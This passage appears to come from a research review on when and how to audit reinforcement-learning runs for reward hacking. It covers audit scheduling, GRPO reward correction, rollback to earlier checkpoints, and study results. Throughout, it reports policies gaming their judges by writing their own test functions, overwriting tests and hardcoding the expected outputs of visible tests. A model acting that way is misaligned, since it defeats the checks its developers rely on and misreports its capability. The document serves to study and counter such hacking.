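SimHack needs an automatic detector for the exploit. To estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers used the detector to label 1,024 sampled answers to each of 992 prompts, about a million in total, which is more than any team could audit by hand. A team that already has such a detector can search every rollout for that exploit and save its human audits for others. But forecasting when the known exploit will emerge is little help in predicting when an unknown one will.

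The simulator also requires reference runs on the same prompts. Those in the main test took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. That is worthwhile for a team comparing many recipes, but not for one planning a single run. It is unclear whether the method works for models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

Auditors would also want a forecast of when the hack rate reaches perhaps 1% or 2%, well before half of rollouts are hacks. By that point, a single random audit has an even chance of finding one. The simulator produces whole trajectories, so a team could use it to estimate the step at which the rate passes 2%, but the published tests of its accuracy use only the 50% threshold.

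### Spacing checks when a forecast exists

A team with a forecast can work out how far to concentrate its checks. Let f(t) be the probability that the onset falls on step t, and n(t) the number of checks per step around that time. The gap between checks is then 1/n(t). If every check after the onset finds the exploit, the average wait is half a gap, so the expected delay is about

∫ f(t) / (2n(t)) dt.

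The checks must add up to the budget B. An extra check near step t reduces the expected delay by about f(t)/(2n(t)²). In the best schedule this saving is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving a check to a more valuable place would shorten the delay. It follows that n(t)² is proportional to f(t), so

n(t) ∝ √f(t).

If the onset is four times as likely at one point as at another, the auditors should check twice as often there. The rule depends only on how likely the onset is at each point relative to the others, so a chance that no exploit emerges doesn't change the schedule.

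Suppose a forecast for a run of 1,000 steps gives the four quarters onset probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. Dividing 500 checks in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities (about 0.316, 0.447, 0.707 and 0.447) gives about 82, 117, 184 and 117 checks. The table compares this schedule with others, first when the forecast is right and then when the true probabilities are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%.

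| Schedule | Checks by quarter | Average delay, forecast right | Average delay, forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 125, 125, 125, 125 | 1.00 steps | 1.00 steps |
| Square root of the forecast | 82, 117, 184, 117 | 0.92 steps | 1.22 steps |
| Proportional to the forecast | 50, 100, 250, 100 | 1.00 steps | 1.73 steps |
| Square root of a half-even forecast | 106, 120, 154, 120 | 0.94 steps | 1.06 steps |

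The square-root rule shortens the delay by only 8% when the forecast is right and, in this example, lengthens it by 22% when the forecast is wrong. Making checks directly proportional to the forecast is no better than an even schedule even when the forecast is right, because slower detection elsewhere exactly cancels out the quicker detection in the third quarter.

For the last row, the team averages the forecast with equal probabilities of 25% before taking square roots. This keeps most of the benefit and reduces the harm if the forecast is wrong. It is a sensible precaution when the forecast covers only known exploits.

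The delays are short because the example assumes that every audit after the onset finds the exploit. At a hack rate of 10%, all the delays are about 19 times as long. The square-root rule still holds approximately if the delay is much shorter than the periods over which the audit rate changes.

Engineers face the same problem with equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone checks it, such as a standby generator. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the checking times that best balance the cost of each check against the cost of leaving a failure undetected. In 1974, Keller simplified the problem by treating the checks as a continuous rate, as in the derivation above.

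In that version, checking stops once someone finds the failure, so the later checks cost nothing if it happens early. The best rate is then

n(t) = √(d × r(t) / 2c),

where c is the cost of a check, d is the cost of each step of delay, and r(t) is the probability of failure at step t if none has happened yet. If that probability is constant, the checks should be evenly spaced. A team with a fixed audit budget and no other use for leftover audits should use f(t). If it could put leftover audits to good use, Keller's version would be more suitable and would move checks later.

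### How precise a forecast has to be

A precise forecast helps much more. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the onset falls within a particular 200-step window of the 1,000-step run. The square-root rule puts 300 of the 500 checks in that window and 200 in the rest of the run. The average delay falls from 1 step with an even schedule to 0.5, though it is 2 steps if the onset falls outside the window. The average delay is shorter than with an even schedule as long as the onset falls inside the window more than 60% of the time.

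SimHack might meet that standard for a known exploit in a familiar environment, at least for the threshold it predicts. A team that knew only the wide range of onsets in the rubric runs would have no reason to choose one narrow window over another.

The invented run shows the danger of forecasting when hacking will pass the wrong threshold. Two of its ten checkpoints make up a fifth of the run, so the same rule gives 150 audits to each of the two checkpoints the team concentrates on and 25 to each of the others. In the second row of the table, the team has a forecast of when hacking will pass 2% and concentrates on checkpoints 5 and 6, while in the third row the forecast is for 50% and the team concentrates on checkpoints 8 and 9.

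| Schedule | Chance of having seen a hack by checkpoint 5 | By checkpoint 6 | By checkpoint 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 61% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Concentrated on the 2% onset | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Concentrated on the 50% onset | 38% | 78% | over 99% |

Both forecasts are correct, since the hack rate passes 2% at checkpoint 6 and 50% at checkpoint 9. But the second forecast leads the auditors to check least while the exploit is spreading. They would do better with an even schedule, or with an earlier window that allows for the time hacking takes to grow from 2% to 50%.

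## Whether a late audit can undo what earlier ones missed

Any audit schedule can miss an exploit while it is rare. How much that matters depends on whether people can still remove the exploit once it is common. If a few training steps can remove it, waiting does little harm, and late audits find plenty of hacks. If training makes the exploit hard to remove, early audits are worth making even though most of them find nothing.

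### How a correction works in GRPO

GRPO reinforces a rollout according to its *advantage* within the group of answers to the same prompt. For a rollout with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A negative advantage makes a rollout less likely. Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation.

In the LeetCode environment of Li and colleagues, where passes earn 3.5 and failures 0.5, suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a prompt are hacks and the other 12 fail. The effect of catching all four hacks depends on the reward they then receive:

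| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.5 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Reward removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward reversed | −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Removing the reward stops the group from reinforcing the exploit, but it doesn't undo earlier reinforcement. Reversing the reward pushes the policy away from the exploit as hard as an unaudited group would push towards it. If a pass earns a reward of a and a failure earns b, the reversed reward is 2b − a.

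GRPO compares answers only within a group, so it needs at least one answer in the group that is not a hack. If all 16 answers are hacks and auditors catch every one, they all receive the same reward of −2.5, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If each rollout were a hack with an independent probability of 95%, about 44% of groups would contain only hacks, compared with almost none at a hack rate of 25%.

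### Removing an exploit from a quarter of rollouts

Li and colleagues started their LeetCode runs from a checkpoint where 24% of rollouts were hacks, and trained for 40 more steps. Their low-pass rule audits the groups with the fewest passes first, until it has checked a set share of all passes. The table gives the hack rate in the last ten steps. They used a full test suite in place of the human auditor, and a caught hack received a reward of −2.5 unless otherwise noted in the table.

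| Audit rule | Share of passes audited | Labels used | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 53% |
| Fewest passes first | 33% | 1,314–1,385 | 0–0.2% |
| Fewest passes first | 20% | about 850 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Fewest passes first | 10% | about 800 | 40–45% |
| Fewest passes first, corrections multiplied by 3.1 | 10% | 456 | 0.04% |
| Groups in random order | 33% | 2,451–2,714 | 36–52% |
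| Single passes at random | 33% | about 2,650 | 46–56% |
| Every pass, reward removed | 100% | 5,161 in one run | 1–21% |
| Every pass, reward reversed | 100% | roughly 4,000 (estimate) | 0% |

At the 33% budget, the low-pass rule worked with all three random seeds. On test problems that the policy had not trained on, 15% of the starting checkpoint's answers were hacks. This fell to 0.1–0.3% after low-pass audits and rose to 49–62% after audits in random order. Countdown-Code also began with about a quarter of rollouts hacking, and a single run of each rule there ended with a hack rate of 0.08% for low-pass audits and 50% for random order.

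This is good evidence that a late correction can work, but its success depends on which rollouts are audited and how much the reward changes. In LeetCode, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left hacking at 46% when the audits only removed the reward, about the same as auditing eight groups at random. Reversing the reward in the groups with the fewest passes reduced hacking to 0.04%.

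### The threshold at low budgets

The low-pass rule failed in both runs with a budget of 10% of passes and succeeded in both runs at 20%. At 10%, the corrections in the audited groups were too small to outweigh the reinforcement of uncaught hacks.

A larger penalty reduced hacking only temporarily. With a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks at the 10% budget, the hack rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20 but was back up to 10.2% by steps 36–40. When Li and colleagues cleared the optimizer's record of earlier updates and continued the run, the hack rate reached 44.9% within ten steps.

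GRPO's formula helps to explain why. It divides the difference between a response's reward and the group's mean by the group's standard deviation, and a larger penalty increases both. In the example above, a fully audited group gives each hack an advantage of −1.68 whether the penalty is −2.5 or −11.5. No advantage in a group of 16 can fall below −3.75. In the experiment on audit frequency, where the algorithm did not rescale rewards, large fines were limited in a different way, by the erratic updates they caused.

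Multiplying the change in advantage after the division avoids the limit. With a multiplier of 3.1, the 10% budget was enough in the one run that used it. That run needed 456 labels, which would fit within the invented run's budget of 500. However, the researchers had calculated the multiplier from a separate sample with complete strong-test labels, and a team relying on human audits would not have such a sample.

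A similar sample can also indicate in advance whether a budget is large enough. Li and colleagues added up the advantages that all the hacks in a sample would have after the planned audits. If the total is negative, the next update should push the policy away from hacking. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the total at the starting checkpoint correctly predicted whether hacking would almost disappear or persist. But each sample covered about 1,000 prompts, and one contained 5,250 passes, far more than a small team could label by hand.

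The relapse is a reason to save some audits for after the hack rate has fallen. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also reports a repeatable three-phase pattern in which hacking declines during training and then returns. The rebound depended strongly on how scarce legitimate rewards were during the decline. A policy that gets little reward from doing the task properly has more to gain from returning to an exploit.

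### How a percentage budget changes spending

When the budget is a share of passes, the number of audits per step falls as hacks disappear. In one of the LeetCode runs, about 42% of rollouts passed at the end under the low-pass rule. With 256 rollouts per step and a third of passes audited, that is about 35 audits per step. Under random group order, hacking had raised the pass rate to about 80%, which required about 67 audits per step.

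The audit rate rises as hacking spreads and falls as it declines, so this approach resembles a trigger that needs no separate drift signal. But it is risky for a team with a fixed number of audits, because the budget runs out fastest when the correction fails. At 67 audits per step, a budget of 500 would run out during the eighth step.

The rule also uses many audits when there is nothing to correct. Applying it during the 80 steps before the experiment began would have taken roughly 2,700 audits if the policy had solved about 40% of problems throughout. Waiting until hacks are common therefore makes reward correction possible with fewer audits, provided that correction still works by then.

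### Making a few audits stand for many

Inverse-probability weighting, which removes the bias from selective audits when measuring an error rate, can also be used to correct rewards. If auditors check each pass with probability p, and the intended reward for a hack is c, each caught hack receives

a + (c − a)/p.

The average reward across caught and uncaught hacks is then c. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues used a = 1.2, c = −0.8 and p = 0.28, so each caught hack received −5.94. With p = 0.01, each would have received −198.8.

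Such extreme rewards cause problems when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If auditors catch one hack in a group of four hacks and four failures, the caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, and the failures get +0.17 each. The update still reinforces the uncaught hacks, and more strongly than the failures. In the run that kept the division, 19% of rollouts were still hacks at the end.

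Without the division, weighting cut hacking to below 1% in all three runs, but the final policies' test accuracy was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of policies trained with the low-pass rule. When the researchers weighted the advantages of whole groups instead of single rewards, the loss was 8.0 to 11.5 points.

The loss seems to come from noise, because auditing every pass, which both weighted methods are meant to approximate, gave accuracy within about two points of the low-pass rule. Low-pass auditing gives a biased but steadier estimate of the full correction, and it used 28% as many labels as the full audit. A low final hack rate therefore does not show that a late correction did no harm, so auditors should also keep some labels to check that the policy can still do the task.

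### Starting after hacking has spread further

No run in these experiments started audits before hacking was common, so they cannot show how much an earlier start would have helped. Li and colleagues did test a later start and found that the low-pass rule, with a 20% budget and the usual penalty, left hacking at 31% when audits began at step 120, compared with 0.1–0.3% when they began at step 80.

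This is the study's most direct evidence that delay matters, though it comes from a single pilot run. The unaudited run from step 80 had a 53% hack rate after 31–40 further steps, so the policy at step 120 probably hacked about half the time.

The later correction may have failed for two reasons. One is that hacks become harder to target. In other runs where hacking spread, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than random groups.

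The other is that rewarding correct answers can reinforce an exploit. The main exploit in this environment was for the policy to write its own test function, which the weak judge ran. If the answer also passed the real tests, the researchers counted it as correct. By the end of the unaudited run, 98% of answers contained such a function, although only 53% were hacks. Correct answers that contained the function kept their full reward, so training continued to reinforce writing it. After the successful low-pass audits, fewer than 0.4% of answers contained the function.

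So the hack rate can be 53% even when the behaviour is nearly universal. Auditors who record only whether an answer is right would miss this, but they could see how far the exploit has spread by also recording suspicious methods. In Xu's video experiment, a late penalty likewise had less effect than an early one.

Slower and longer training might still have removed the exploit. All the audited runs had 40-step windows and models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers tested whether hacking returned afterwards only in the continued heavy-penalty run. They also assumed that the strong test made no mistakes, but human auditors with a consistent blind spot could steer the policy towards hacks they fail to notice.

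### When audits outweigh the pressure to hack

Moya and colleagues provide a mathematical account of the contest between audits and training. Let p be the share of answers the judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Training with the judge alone changes the log-odds of a hack among accepted answers at the rate

p(1 − p) × (L + q‖D‖²).

D is the difference between the average parameter change that makes hacks more likely and the average parameter change that makes correct answers more likely. L measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks. It can be positive or negative.

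The second term grows with q if D stays the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. This agrees with the argument for early auditing that the benefits of early corrections compound. But a sufficiently negative L can reverse the growth.

The proposed correction uses audit labels to push hacks down without slowing the growth in the acceptance rate. Let D′ be the part of D that remains once the direction that raises acceptance has been removed, and let λ be the strength of the correction. If audits cover every hack, the formulas in the paper imply that the correction lowers the log-odds at the rate

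λp × q(1 − q)‖D′‖².

If L is zero, audits reduce the share of hacks when

λ > [(1 − p)/(1 − q)] × ‖D‖²/‖D′‖².

With everything else fixed, the strength needed to reverse hacking is proportional to 1/(1 − q). Compared with q = 25%, it is 1.5 times as high at q = 50%, 3.75 times at q = 80%, and 15 times at q = 95%. As correct answers disappear, it becomes harder to move probability from hacks to correct answers, much as in GRPO groups that contain only hacks.

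If the correction remains strong enough throughout, the starting point matters less. Moya and colleagues prove that the share of hacks at time t is then at most

q(0)e^(−λκt) + [G/(4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is, and G is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacking. The first term shows the influence of the starting share fading exponentially. The second is what continuing pressure can leave behind. The bound supports late auditing only if κ does not become tiny, which is most doubtful when nearly all accepted answers are hacks.

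Auditors can miss some hacks as long as pushing the policy away from the audited hacks also pushes it away from the others. That is plausible if the unaudited hacks use the same exploit on different prompts, but less so if they use another exploit. The effect can also weaken or reverse as the policy changes, so a correction that worked for one batch of labels may stop working later. The theory assumes continuous training with exact labels and gradients, but with real batches, a small sample of audits may push the policy in the wrong direction.

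The language-model experiment in the same paper suggests that audits can still work when they start late. The policy first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers was still enough to reach the 95.2% correctness mentioned earlier. But the model had only half a billion parameters, and it had already learned from as many correct answers as hacks.

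Li and colleagues had much less success with this method in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy within one step, and an adapted version left hacking at 65%. The original guarantees did not cover their adaptation, and they ran it only once. Still, the contrast suggests that a quarter of passes may not be enough in every environment.

### Improving the judge after the policy has drifted

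Even when audits improve the judge, the policy does not immediately improve. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of preference training, and each new judge came closer to the simulated annotator. The annotator had 7 billion parameters, the judge 70 million and the policy 410 million.

What happened to the policy depended on where each round began:

| Starting point for each new round | Result |
|---|---|
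| The original policy, before any reinforcement learning | Most robust, with improvement in every round |
| The final policy from the previous round | Over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover |
| A mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters | Improved steadily on average, but could not rescue the worst runs |

Policies that continued training from the previous round averaged a gold reward of zero or less in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared them with policies that combined preference labels in the same way but restarted from the original model each round. The restarted policies kept improving, so a shortage of new labels alone does not explain the failure.

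The researchers attribute the failure to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training. A policy that almost always gives the same kind of answer rarely produces a better one for the judge to reward. This would also explain why the LeetCode correction worked from step 80, when most answers were still free of the exploit.

In the LeetCode study, the strong test corrected rewards at every step, and the problem was one recognizable exploit. In the preference experiment, by contrast, the annotator's labels arrived only between rounds, the decline in quality was more diffuse, and the policy and judge were small. With a judge of 160 million parameters, the mixed starting point worked considerably better, so the result does not mean that an over-optimized policy can never recover.

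### Damage outside the audited task

Hacking learned in one task can spread to others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown-Code models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language model identified as hacks rose from 3% for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 38% after training. The policy had learned to overwrite tests in Countdown-Code, but its exploit on HumanEval was to write code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests.

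Training with a penalty for detected hacks reduced the HumanEval figure to 15%, still five times the original rate. The penalty applied from the start of reinforcement learning, so this did not test late correction, but the policy had already learned to cheat from its example solutions. A late audit that removes an exploit from the training task may therefore leave related behaviour in other tasks, which auditors would need to check before concluding that the repair was complete.

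The method of repair also affected how often the model solved problems correctly. In Countdown-Code, the share of correct solutions recovered with penalties. Strict instructions not to modify the tests suppressed hacking faster, but the share of correct solutions fell to zero.

### Returning to a saved checkpoint

Developers can return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread instead of correcting the compromised policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends going back to the last clean checkpoint, doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples.

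Repairing the judge is the most important step. In the invented run, the hack rate at checkpoint 4 is already 0.5%, so returning there without repairing the judge would probably produce the same exploit again. A stronger penalty for moving away from that checkpoint may delay the exploit, but it does not distinguish bad changes from good ones, and Moya and colleagues prove that such a penalty cannot by itself guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers.

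Rolling back to a checkpoint loses the compute used since then. In the invented run, returning to checkpoint 4 means repeating a tenth of the run if auditors discover the exploit at checkpoint 5, three tenths if they discover it at checkpoint 7, and six tenths if they discover it at the final acceptance check. The team also loses any legitimate improvement from those steps, though it may regain it during the repeat.

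For small experiments, repeating the training can cost much less than correcting the model with human labels. Each 40-step run by Li and colleagues took about two hours on one graphics processor. The successful run with the fewest labels used 456, which would take a person 38 hours at five minutes per label. Training would also have to pause for the auditors, because each step took only about three minutes. A late correction could be cheaper for a large run, where a few days of training use a great deal of hardware.

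Auditors can avoid labelling hundreds of rollouts by hand if engineers can write a detector for the exploit. Engineers can use it to find a suitable checkpoint from saved rollouts, and to correct every hack it detects in the repeated run. In LeetCode, reversing the reward on all hacks removed them in all three runs. Auditors would need only enough audits to discover the exploit and check the detector, and could use the rest to look for other exploits.

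The training environments may well contain exploits other than the one an audit finds. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that a search of its training environments found many exploits that had not appeared during training and that existing clean-up procedures did not cover. In one common type, a coding agent finds the published fix for a bug instead of working it out from the bug report. A rollback after a late audit therefore gives developers a chance to repair more than the exploit they saw.

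The option of rolling back to an earlier checkpoint weakens the case for early auditing but does not remove it. Rollback limits the damage from an exploit missed during training, as long as auditors find the exploit before release and the team has kept suitable checkpoints. But the later they find it, the more training the team must redo, and subtle over-optimization may leave no obvious clean checkpoint to return to.

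### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would give the same audit budget to policies with different hack rates. Researchers could save checkpoints from an unaudited run when the hack rate reached 1%, 5%, 25%, 50% and 80%, then start audits from each one. Every run would get 500 labels in total, rather than a fixed share of passes, and use the same rule for choosing rollouts and correcting rewards.

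Audits that started early would find far fewer hacks. If 40% of rollouts were correct and 1% were hacks, 500 audits of randomly chosen passes would find about 12 hacks. If hacks rose to 25% of rollouts, the same number of audits would find about 190. The experiment would show whether the few early corrections help more than the larger number of later ones because the exploit has had less time to spread.

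Each condition would need several random seeds because onsets varied so much between repeated runs in *SimHack*. Researchers could also compare policies that reached the same hack rate after different amounts of training. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether an exploit is hard to remove because the hack rate is high or because it was reinforced for a long time.

At the speed of the LeetCode runs, five starting rates with five seeds each would take about 50 GPU-hours for 40 steps. Training for another 80 steps after the audits end to see whether hacking returns would bring the total to about 150 GPU-hours. Researchers should measure correct answers and attempted exploits as well as the hack rate, and include a rollback condition with the same total compute. Another version with delayed and occasionally wrong labels would be closer to human auditing.

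If the final policies were equally good from every starting hack rate, waiting would be safe and early audits would have little value for correction. If recovery became much worse above some hack rate, auditors would aim to find the exploit before it reached that rate.
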